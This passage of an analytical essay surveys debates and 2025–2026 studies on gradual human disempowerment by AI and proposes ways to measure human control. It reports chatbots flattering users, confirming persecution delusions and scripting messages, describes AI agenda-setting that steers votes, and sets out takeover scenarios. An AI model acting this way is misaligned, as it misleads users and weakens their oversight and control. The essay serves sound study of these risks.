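Kulveit objected that culture shapes what customers want. He claimed that people in India and Pakistan with almost no money run anonymous accounts that influence what Elon Musk thinks, although he is more than ten million times richer than they are. Davidson replied that Musk remains exceptionally productive and that people would still own the AI systems that make the culture.

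A reader of the exchange offered a better defence of the customer, arguing that the courtiers of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who mocked people like them, because hardly anyone on their side was as witty. With AI, the reader said, a group that paid for only 1 per cent of what people read could make its share about as entertaining as the rest, so people could choose the ideas that served them. This seems right about entertainment, but it depends on people being able to tell which ideas serve them. Comfortable readers may prefer a clever article assuring them that all is well to one about who runs their council.

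### Whether people could act once the problem appeared

Davidson also argued, on practical grounds, that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait. Work on preventing a sudden takeover is urgent because there would be no time to respond to one, whereas people would have years to watch gradual disempowerment happen, understand it and ask AI for help. If everybody were losing power, they would also all have a strong reason to stop it.

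On this argument, human control might fall, but comfort would not hide the fall for long. The statistics in the illustration support this, since investment of 40 or 50 per cent of GDP would be public knowledge years before it reached 86 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that people who can see the figures may no longer be able to do anything about them. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether a society that already judges information poorly would recognise the problem and coordinate a response.

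Millidge expects the change to take many decades or even centuries, because somebody has to build the power stations and factories. That would give people plenty of time to act, but Christiano's year would not. In either case, waiting is sensible only if people keep the means to act later, such as the second town's two accountants.

### Whether handing over control would be so bad

Some people accept the whole forecast but do not consider the loss of human influence a harm. Davidson suggests that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. He compares human decision-making in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

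The comparison supports Davidson's argument less than it appears to. Parents decide for a ten-year-old so that she can decide for herself at twenty, and Tocqueville objected to his mild despots because they had no such plan. Davidson's argument is strong when people can take a decision back whenever they are unhappy with the results, but in that case they have not lost control of it. If the handover were permanent, people would have to be right about the AI before they had seen how it used the power.

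In a comment on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett agreed with Millidge that people would probably lose their power, but thought that a peaceful loss need not be bad. He suggested that sophisticated AI systems might deserve a share in the future, just as human children do. He also argued that aristocrats had been individuals who didn't all share a single class interest. Many gained from industry, he said, and in time they came to care more about other people's welfare than about their class's rule.

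Barnett's argument would work only if the AI systems could benefit, and nobody knows whether they can. Even then, people would still have lost something, although the AI systems' gain would outweigh it. Another commenter jokingly asked for all of Barnett's possessions, since Barnett could always change his values to be pleased about it. Likewise, anyone can become content with losing control by learning to care about whoever gets it, as Berlin's tyrant would have wanted.

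Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, says in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025) that people could in principle plan a good future that they do not control. He considers this extremely hard, and expects it to go much worse if they lose control by accident. A country that handed over power on purpose could decide what the machines had to protect while it could still enforce this. People who lose control gradually as life gets more comfortable have no such opportunity, because at each step they are only agreeing to a slightly better service.

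## What users of AI gain, lose and notice, 2025 and 2026

Many people already accept small improvements of this kind when they ask a chatbot how to answer a message or solve a problem. Researchers have studied the effects on these people by analysing real conversations and by taking the AI away to see how they manage. The studies cover individuals rather than countries, but they can test how well people notice when AI has left them worse off. The forecasts mostly rely on assumptions about this.

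### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in one week of December 2025. They looked for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values.

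The paper's example is a woman deciding whether to support a local project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking jobs above nature, against her own values. Or she might be short of time and let it write a letter to the authorities that doesn't express what she thinks.

Being situationally disempowered is different from losing control. By this definition, a prisoner who decides very little is not situationally disempowered if he understands his position and acts on his values as far as he can. A resident of the invented town who knows that nobody there can write a budget is not situationally disempowered either. A man who sends his girlfriend an AI-written message he doesn't mean is situationally disempowered that evening, but he can still write the next one himself.

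Conversations seldom reveal a user's values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for each kind of disempowerment. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls her patient's prescriptions and explains his illness to him. She could easily mislead him, but that doesn't mean she does.

| Kind of potential | What could happen | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe something false | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot |
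| Value judgement distortion | The user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions that depend on her values | The user does this with many decisions in several areas of life |

AI models did most of the reading to protect users' privacy. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as plain technical help. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of the ratings checked were within one level of a human rater's. This is a lenient standard with only four levels, because a rater who always answered "mild" would fail only on the severe cases. The rates are therefore rough, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge.

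Severe cases were rare. Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

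About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5 per cent of those on health. Software development accounted for about 40 per cent of all use, but less than 1 per cent of those conversations had such potential.

These rates are shares of conversations. The share of users affected could be quite different, and it can't be worked out from these rates. Severe cases are almost certainly not spread evenly across users, since a man who thinks that spies are following him may talk to a chatbot about little else. If they were spread evenly, someone who started three conversations a day would have slightly more than an even chance of at least one case of severe reality distortion potential within a year.

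In the severe cases, users had usually asked for the kind of response Claude gave. Some wanted it to confirm that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and it confirmed this in capital letters. Others asked what to say to someone they were dating, and it told them exactly what to write, which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before sending the message. Users who asked for a moral verdict on a partner or a colleague rarely argued with the answer.

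### High ratings and regret

Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a larger share of thumbs up than average, in all three kinds. People apparently like being agreed with and told what to do, at least at the time. Sharma and colleagues allow that this may also reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else, in which case it is less clear that anything has gone wrong.

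They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or saying that she regretted taking Claude's advice. In the main sample, they found signs that reality distortion had occurred in 0.048 per cent of conversations (about 720) and that action distortion had occurred in 0.018 per cent (about 270). They found no such case for value judgements.

In the rated data, people who had adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs up than average, but people who had acted or judged against their own values gave far fewer.

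In one group of about 50 cases, people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, mostly to romantic interests, relatives and former partners. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and that they should have trusted their intuition. Some recipients blocked them. In another group of about 50, people had come to believe in conspiracies or hidden surveillance, and some ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of these people went on believing.

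Regret was one of the main signs Sharma and colleagues used to identify people who had acted against their values, so naturally the people they found were dissatisfied. The method would miss someone who sent a message she didn't mean and never thought about it again. The study is therefore weak evidence that people notice when AI leads them to act against their values. There is better evidence that they don't notice when it misleads them about facts, though it is hardly surprising that people who hold a false belief don't rate Claude lower for it.

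Few of these cases were comfortable, either. Losing money or a partner hurts, even if the person blames someone else. So the study offers good evidence that users' approval doesn't reliably show whether they were harmed, but little evidence about losses that never hurt.

The share of rated interactions with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. Anthropic had just released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rise continued for months, so the new models cannot fully explain it. A shift towards riskier topics cannot fully explain it either, because the rates also rose within those topics. Better models may also make fewer plain mistakes, which would give people less reason to rate answers about code and make emotional conversations a larger share of the ratings. Signs of actual harm also rose in the summer,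 but fell again towards the end of the year.

The data cover only users who chose to leave a rating, and they may differ a good deal from other users. Each rating also applies to a whole conversation, so nobody knows how the same user would have rated a franker answer. Sharma and Miles McCain worked for Anthropic when they did the study, and the company has an interest in finding that its product does not disempower people. Outsiders cannot examine the conversations, although the team has published the instructions it gave the AI raters. The other two team members, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had already warned of gradual disempowerment in their paper with Kulveit, so any bias they had would more likely be toward finding it.

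High ratings for disempowering answers would matter more if developers trained chatbots to get high ratings. Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, a program that predicts which of several answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to select among them. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the answers in general. So on this test, the preference model did not favour disempowering answers, but it did little to discourage them.

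### Flattery that people rate highly

Experiments, unlike ratings of real conversations, can show what people would have done after a different answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues, reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in all. "Sycophantic" AI tells users what they want to hear. Cheng and colleagues first tested 11 leading AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

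In one of the experiments, participants talked to an AI about a quarrel from their own lives. Those who got a flattering version were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. Yet they rated its answers better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

This is stronger evidence than the thumbs-up data because the team randomly chose who would be flattered. It measures what people said they were willing to do, and some quarrels are not worth mending. But on average the flattering AI had no better reason to take the user's side, so the extra confidence it produced was mostly unearned. Some of the harm also falls on people who never used the AI, such as the friend who does not get an apology. That friend has good reason to notice that something is wrong but may not know that a chatbot was involved.

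### What students could do and what they thought they could do

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compares skill with belief in a field experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the results in 2025. In each session, pupils practised mathematics they had already covered in class, then sat an exam on their own. During practice, one group used GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which the researchers had instructed, with advice from teachers, to help without undermining learning. A third had only its notes and textbook.

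Pupils who practised with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher in practice than the group without AI, and those who used GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than the group without AI, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well as that group.

Pupils with GPT Base often asked for the solution and copied it. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that these pupils did not think they had learned less or would do worse as a result. The GPT Tutor group thought it had done significantly better than the others but had not, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where some of the researchers work, reports that even high achievers were too optimistic.

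So one group failed to notice a loss, and the other believed in a gain that did not show up in the exam. This suggests that getting a lot of answers right with help makes people feel they have learned, whether or not they have. The pupils seem to have judged their learning by how well practice went, which would be sensible if they had done the practice themselves.

The experiment is limited evidence of decline. The pupils got less out of a revision session than they might have, but they did not forget mathematics they had once mastered. The sessions covered about 15 per cent of the year's mathematics, and the exam came straight after the practice. The difference between the two tutors also shows that the loss depended on how the team had set up the AI, so getting help does not have to cause it.

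### Giving up once the help has gone

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether adults would keep trying to solve problems after losing AI help. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. About half of the participants worked with GPT-5 in a panel beside the problems. GPT-5 already had each solution, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The team then removed the panel without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right.

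| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, fairer comparison | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in the first experiment is partly an artefact. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people who could not do fractions could reach three by copying from the AI. The AI group therefore kept more weak participants. In the second experiment, the team used a short unaided test to decide whom to exclude, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. That difference was clearer in the reading experiment,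 but there the team also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the 77 per cent solved by people who never had AI. The few who had AI but ignored it solved 89 per cent. But participants chose how to use the AI. Those who ignored it can't have learned anything from it, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with, and the same may be true of those who asked for hints.

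Participants in a paid survey also lose nothing by skipping a fraction problem, and someone who skips one may still persist with a difficult tax return. Nobody retested the participants a day later, so the effect may wear off within hours or build up over years of daily use.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. People may get used to problems taking seconds, so that ordinary effort feels worse by comparison, or people who always have help may never find out what they can do alone. If the second is right, heavy users might underestimate themselves, whereas the pupils in Turkey overestimated what they had learned. Some people could do one and some the other, or the same person could do both at different times. The team leaves the question of how well people know their own abilities to later research.

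### Young adults who say they depend on AI

In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. About a quarter (74) agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. Participants described dependence as constant use, wanting to save effort and habitually handing tasks over. They also felt that their abilities were wasting away, which left them less confident and feeling inadequate.

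Existing questionnaires for measuring AI dependence did not classify the 74 young adults as dependent. Researchers based many of those questionnaires on addiction, but a person can feel that she no longer writes well and still have no cravings like a drug user's. Either the questionnaires miss a real kind of dependence, or the young adults were using the word "dependent" loosely. Milton and colleagues prefer the first explanation.

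People who described themselves as dependent on chatbots agreed more strongly than the others that they used them to make life easier, and also that they used them to improve their abilities. The wish to improve may be sincere, since someone who worries about her writing has a good reason to seek help with it. But the result suggests that this wish does little to protect people from becoming dependent.

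The participants found chatbots useful and kept using them, but still said that something was wrong, which suggests that comfort doesn't hide the loss completely. But feeling inadequate had also made them less comfortable, so their answers fit the simpler idea that people notice a loss once it becomes unpleasant.

The quarter can't be taken as an estimate for young Americans in general, because the team recruited people through a newsletter for interns and a paid survey site. The team also asked them directly about dependence, which may have suggested it to some of them. Half of the team works for Microsoft, which sells AI assistants. The more important limitation is that the study relied on what young adults said about their abilities, unlike the study in Turkey, which measured a loss that the pupils hadn't noticed. Some of the young adults who reported a loss may be right, and others may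 be comparing themselves with a machine that writes better than they ever did.

*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* describes surveys in which students generally liked generative AI but also worried about relying on it too much.

### When dependence feels like a preference

The young adults minded their dependence, but in June 2026 Margondai, Rader and colleagues suggested in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* that people might eventually stop minding. They call this preference inversion, and they say it has occurred only when a person prefers to go on delegating a task, can no longer do it adequately alone, and discounts or denies the loss.

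They contrast this with rational delegation. A manager who lets AI draft her reports because it is quicker is merely being efficient if she could still write one herself, or if she no longer can but knows what she has given up.

Preference inversion resembles the adaptive preferences that Elster and Sen described, except that it arises from help instead of hardship. Margondai and colleagues say their model is theoretical and needs testing. It predicts that as people delegate more, their unaided ability holds up for a while, then drops sharply past a threshold that differs from person to person. They propose tracking people with and without AI over a long period and regularly having them work unaided. A steady decline in ability would be evidence against the threshold.

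That would be a good test of how skills decay, but it would not establish the third condition. A researcher could measure whether someone prefers to delegate and whether he can still do the job. To show that he discounts the loss, she would also need to know how much it should matter to him. If he says, "I can't do long division any more, and I don't care," he may be in denial, or he may be right that the loss doesn't matter much.

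Researchers could at least separate ignorance from indifference. They could ask long-term users to predict how well they would do without AI, test them, tell them their scores, and then offer free retraining. People who predicted accurately and declined the offer would have delegated knowingly. People who were shocked by their scores and signed up would have been mistaken about their skills but would still want to recover them. Only people who scored poorly and insisted that the score meant nothing would look like cases of preference inversion, and even some of them might have a valid objection to the test.

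A related experiment by Zana Buçinca and others (2021), cited by Margondai and colleagues, supports part of the worry. It tested designs that make people think for themselves before or while they see an AI's advice. The designs made people rely less on wrong advice, but people found them more demanding and liked them less. A company that followed its customers' preferences would probably drop such designs, though preferring an easier design is very different from being unable to manage without it.

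### The sailor who forgets the stars

Losing a skill does not have to mean losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. They do not think she is disempowered, because she can still find out where she is and go where she wants. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on it.

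That seems right as long as the satellites work. If the signal fails in mid-ocean and she has no chart, compass or other way to find her position, she can still choose a destination but can't get there. The US Naval Academy resumed lessons in star navigation in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt the satellites. A navy can want that backup without thinking that every driver needs it.

There is evidence that people lose the skill. According to Margondai and colleagues, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) found that people who had relied more on satellite navigation had poorer spatial memory when they had to find their way without it, and a follow-up three years later supported this finding. For most drivers, avoiding getting lost is worth losing some of this skill. But they would lose some control if the navigation service started sending them past shops that had paid for the traffic and they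 no longer knew the area well enough to notice.

Being able to check the work is therefore more important for control than being able to do the whole job. A doctor who performs colonoscopies needs both skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whom Margondai and colleagues also cite, observed doctors who had routinely used AI in some colonoscopies for several months. In procedures without AI, the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some other change at the hospitals during those months may have caused the decline. But if the doctors did lose skill, they would also be less able to catch the AI's mistakes, and a patient would have no way to tell.

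Margondai and colleagues accept the old finding that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but a pilot whose autopilot fails during landing has no time to relearn. A town might have several months to relearn budgeting, if someone remembers enough to teach it. Losing a skill can therefore mean losing control or only some inconvenience, depending on how quickly a person needs the skill back and whether anyone nearby still has it.

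### From users to societies

Liu and colleagues overstate their findings when they present about 15 minutes of work on fractions as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people will lose influence because companies and governments stop needing them. This could happen even if everyone were excellent at mathematics. A country might also keep control of its institutions through the few thousand people who can do fractions, even if hardly anyone else can. Sharma and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment could occur with or without much situational disempowerment.

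They do suggest how the two might be connected. Before AI competes with people directly, people who work with AI will compete with people who don't. Imagine a newspaper whose editors let an AI choose the front page because it is fast and sells more copies. If its choices don't reflect what the editors think is important, and papers that still choose by hand go out of business, the news will gradually stop reflecting anyone's judgement. Each editor could still be well paid and pleased with the results. This is plausible, and it makes the individual studies relevant, but no one has yet shown that it is happening.

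The effect of AI on a society can be larger or smaller than the sum of its effects on individuals. If a friend flatters you about a quarrel, the harm is limited to that quarrel, and another friend may tell you the opposite. But if the same few models flatter hundreds of millions of people, those people's errors may all lean the same way, and the other friend may have asked the same model. The effect can also be smaller, because teachers, editors, auditors and spouses catch many mistakes that the person making them does not see.

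At the school in Turkey, for example, the pupils did not realise they had learned less, but anyone who compared the groups' exam marks could see it. The school had an exam because schools have always had reasons to check what pupils can do alone. A town council has no habit of making such checks, and its residents would have to know what to test.

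## Measuring control apart from welfare, 2026

Residents cannot judge how much control they have lost by how they feel or how well their services run. If comfort hides a loss of control, people will report being just as satisfied in surveys after the loss as before it. Gross domestic product doesn't reveal the loss either, because it measures what an economy produces without recording who or what decided to produce it.

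In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) points out that AI systems can become very good at satisfying wants they helped to create, so satisfied customers are weak evidence of a good life. Ruan accepts output and prices as partial evidence, but holds that at critical thresholds a gain of one kind cannot make up for a loss of another. Suppose a town scores 50 out of 100 for both welfare and control, and ten years later scores 90 for welfare and 20 for control. An index that averages the two would rise from 50 to 55 despite the loss of control, so control should be measured separately.

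### Counting the groups that can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes a way to measure human control separately from welfare, using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn many preferences into one decision. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision, and it is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are people.

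In their model, people can lose control in three ways. They can lose their places in the deciding group, AI systems can gain places in it, or AI systems can choose which options the group sees.

Suppose five human councillors decide by majority. Any three of them can settle a vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all human. The town then gives two of the five seats to AI systems. There are still ten minimal coalitions, but only one is all human. Six contain one AI and three contain both.

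If both AI seats run the same model, they will probably vote the same way and need only one of the three remaining councillors to win. If each councillor were as likely to vote yes as no, the AIs would win seven votes in eight. A councillor might hardly notice, because she would still be on the winning side 63 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent when all five members were human.

The council's decisions may improve throughout. Suppose every question has a right answer, which a councillor finds 60 per cent of the time and an AI 90 per cent, and that members err independently, except for AIs that always vote together.

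| Who votes | Minimal coalitions | All-human ones | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 10 | 68% |
| Three people | 3 | 3 | 65% |
| Three people and two AIs that vote separately | 10 | 1 | 88% |
| Three people and two AIs that always vote together | 4 | 1 | 86% |
| Two people and three AIs that always vote together | 1 | 0 | 90% |

The council makes its best decisions when its two human members can no longer change any of them. It is then in the end state that Moon and Boudreaux describe, where a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Giving the AIs a third seat improves accuracy by only 4 percentage points but takes away the human members' last chance of winning. Moon and Boudreaux want to track coalitions over time partly to catch sudden changes like this one.

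No single metric is enough. Removing two councillors without replacing them leaves every coalition human but shrinks the minimal coalitions from three members to two. Only the change in size shows that fewer people are needed to decide. Adding two AIs leaves the size at three and changes only the composition. A company with a single human owner also has one minimal coalition that decides everything, so the end state alone doesn't show that AI has taken over.

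The count also has to include decisions about who gets a seat. Residents keep the most important kind of control if they can vote the three AIs off the council next May, but not if the AIs would have to agree to their own removal. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar distinction between how much influence people have now and how likely they are to lose it for good. A country that hands its budget to AI under a law that expires after one year has little influence over that budget during the year, but may be almost sure to regain it. Sienicki and Sienicki give each quantity a symbol but do not estimate either for a real society.

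### What a count of votes misses

A simple count of votes shows no loss of human control in the invented town, because people hold every council seat and every minimal coalition is made up of people. But nobody there can write a budget, and the software decides what the council votes on.

Suppose the town could afford any one of 40 projects and the software presents three. The councillors debate the three and choose one, but have no say over the other 37. Boudreaux told RAND that he considers agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people would not know about the options an AI had left out.

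An AI can control the result without leaving anything out. Suppose two of the five councillors prefer a library to a road and a road to a swimming pool. Two others prefer the road, then the pool, then the library. The fifth prefers the pool, then the library, then the road. In votes between two projects, the library beats the road, the road beats the pool and the pool beats the library. If the council votes on two projects first and then on the winner against the third, the third always wins. Software that sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the winner, even though people cast every vote. The coalitions would also look entirely human if all five councillors asked the same chatbot how to vote.

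One remedy is to call a coalition decisive only if it could get any feasible project adopted, including one that the software never mentioned. To apply that standard, somebody has to know which feasible projects the software left out. A councillor could write her own list before she sees the software's and then compare the two. Boudreaux similarly sets out his own ideas before he asks an AI model anything, because he worries that he will accept whatever it gives him.

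*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies social choice theory to the design of AI systems. It treats a deployed system as a rule for turning many people's preferences into one result, which researchers can test against formal standards. One standard might be that a town's software must never choose a pool if every resident would prefer a road. Such tests could make the software more responsive to residents, but residents would still need a way to replace it if it failed.

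*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines AI assistants that help one person at a bystander's expense, and measures influence without using votes. It defines the bystander's "empowerment" as the mutual information between her actions and what happens afterwards, which is roughly how much an observer could learn about the outcome from knowing what she did.

Suppose some parents have a 50% chance of petitioning for a school crossing, and the town builds one only if they petition. Their choice carries one bit of information about the outcome, but it would carry none if the software built the crossing either way. Measuring only whether the crossing is still possible would not reveal this loss, and neither would a survey, because the parents would be satisfied in both cases.

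This measure fits a comfortable loss of control better than a vote count does. It is harder to use outside a simulation, because someone has to estimate what would have happened if the parents had acted differently. It also works better for groups than for single voters, since one vote among thousands carries almost no information about the result even in a healthy democracy.

### Which indicators have real data

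Besides coalitions, people have proposed several simpler signs of who is in control:

| Indicator | Real data so far |
|---|---|
| How often people override AI | Police risk scores in Spain and a coding tool |
| AI's share of decisions | About 400,000 coding sessions |
| AI's share of spending | None comparable |
| How well people manage without AI | Experiments on individuals, few on institutions |

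Boudreaux would also track how much time people have to decide and how many kinds of task each AI system handles.

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect, but it can easily be misread. Spanish police use a program called VioGén to assess the risk of further violence to women who report abuse. The score affects what protection a woman gets, from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button. Officers may raise a score by hand, but they kept the automatic result in 95 per cent of cases, according to a 2014 study cited in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* concludes that the police are leaving the decision to an algorithm.

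That may be right, but the police would also keep most scores if most scores were good. Suppose a program gives 1,000 scores, 50 of them wrong, and officers change 50. If they change the 50 wrong ones, they are in full control of the result. If they pick 50 at random, they will correct only two or three errors on average. The override rate is 5 per cent in both cases. A better test would be to slip some wrong scores into a training exercise and count how many the officers catch.

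The override rate also depends on what people have to approve. In Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting AI write and run software, users approve 97 per cent of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave both figures and announced that from 14 August an automatic check would replace most single-action requests in new sessions on several subscription plans, unless users had chosen otherwise. Users who still review Claude's plans may lose little control this way. But nobody can calculate an override rate for requests that users no longer receive, so a fall in the number of overrides could mean that people agree more or that they have fewer chances to disagree.

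An earlier Anthropic study found that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code work without approving individual steps in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, though The Decoder describes that increase as small. People who approve fewer steps may still be watching for moments when they need to intervene.

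Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) also measured AI's share of decisions directly. It used an AI model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and classify each as made by the user or by Claude. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only about 20 per cent of those about how to do it.

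A single figure for all decisions would have hidden this difference. The invented town's council could use the same method by asking who chose the budget's priorities and who did the calculations. If the council chose the priorities and the software did the calculations, it would not be alarming that the software made most of the decisions.

Experts also got Claude to do more per instruction than novices did, about twelve actions compared with five. So a person can delegate a lot of work because she knows exactly what she wants, and a high AI share does not show that she has lost control. The study left out sessions that run without a person, where people probably decide least. Anthropic, which built the classifier, also sells the tool.

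Delegation is not rising everywhere. Anthropic found in January 2026 that people were learning from Claude, getting feedback or working through a task with it in just over half of conversations on its website, a larger share than before. In traffic from other companies' software, most use was still automated. Sharma and colleagues found that signs that users were vulnerable had increased in real conversations, reaching a moderate level in about 4 per cent of rated interactions by November 2025.

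No comparable data exist for spending. National accounts could show households' share of spending falling, as in the earlier example of a tenfold rise in output, but banks or shops would have to record whether a person or an AI chose each purchase. The records would also have to separate routine purchases from important ones, because a household that lets an assistant reorder its washing powder has hardly lost any control.

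None of these indicators gives a level at which people should worry. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that even for military systems alone, researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. It suggests that long-term studies might then detect a decline before its worst effects. Boudreaux told RAND that his team is developing "agency audits", which would assess how a new AI model affects human decision-making.

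### Trying to manage without AI

An override rate cannot show whether people could take over if they had to. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend checking whether an organisation could restore human decision-making and still has the expertise, knowledge and procedures to do it. Researchers have taken AI away from pupils and survey participants for an hour or less. Hospitals practise working on paper in case their computers fail, but getting through an interruption doesn't show that staff could take over a decision permanently.

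The invented town could hold a trial every other year. Staff would have six weeks to produce a budget for one department, such as roads, using the accounts and the legal requirements but not the software's draft. The town would have to be able to use the budget lawfully, but it could be worse than the software's. The town would record how long the work took, what it cost, which mistakes an outside auditor found and how many people knew how to do it. This would show whether the town relied on one person, while she still worked there.

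Even a successful trial can be misleading. A council that knows the date can hire a consultant for six weeks, so an auditor should sometimes choose the department at short notice. The supplier may let staff export the accounts during a trial but refuse when the town wants to cancel the contract. Staff might also write a good budget that the council would never dare to adopt. To test its authority as well as its skill, the council should occasionally use a budget written by staff for a small department where an error would do little damage.

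How often to hold trials depends on how fast people forget. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models human capability and delegation together. It assumes that learning takes practice and some existing capability, and that people forget what they don't use. People who have forgotten most of a skill would therefore find it harder to relearn, so a gradual loss could become irreversible. Park and colleagues fitted the model to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, and found a critical threshold. This is a reason for a town to hold its first trial while the old finance staff still work there, though the threshold doesn't show how many years the town has.

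Trials cover only some of the reasons Boudreaux gives for why a loss of control might become permanent. They can test whether people have kept the skills and how disruptive it would be to remove the AI. But they cannot show whether an AI system that was really in charge would give power back, because switching it off for the trial would require its permission.

### Acting when most people are content

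A council that fails its trial still has to decide what to do, and most residents may want it to do nothing. Making them keep a finance office would be paternalistic if the reason were that self-government is good for them, but not if the reason were that their children or a neighbouring town may need it.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how AI affects what people learn. In the model, a person who works something out for herself learns about her own situation and adds a little to what everybody knows. When AI gives her an answer that suits her situation, she makes less effort, and shared knowledge grows more slowly or shrinks. She benefits from the answer, but the loss of shared knowledge harms other people too. According to the MIT Stone Center, the model implies that moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, while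 very accurate AI can leave them worse off.

Nobody has confirmed this theoretical result for a real community. Giving people worse AI on purpose, which the result might seem to justify if taken literally, could harm those who need a correct diagnosis. Paying some people to keep learning would protect the shared knowledge without taking a good tool from anyone.

Governments and companies could respond in four main ways:

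| Response | Paternalism | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Require a minimum of human participation | High if only for residents' own good, low if it protects others | Slower and sometimes worse decisions |
| Keep the ability to reverse | Low | Staff and regular trials |
| Design AI to return decisions to users | Mild, or none if users choose the setting | Time and annoyance |
| Leave people to choose | None | Possible loss of the alternative |

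Moon and Boudreaux suggest considering minimum human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. In the five-member council example, requiring people to hold at least three seats would lower the share of right decisions from 90 per cent to 86 or 88, which seems a small loss for keeping a human majority.

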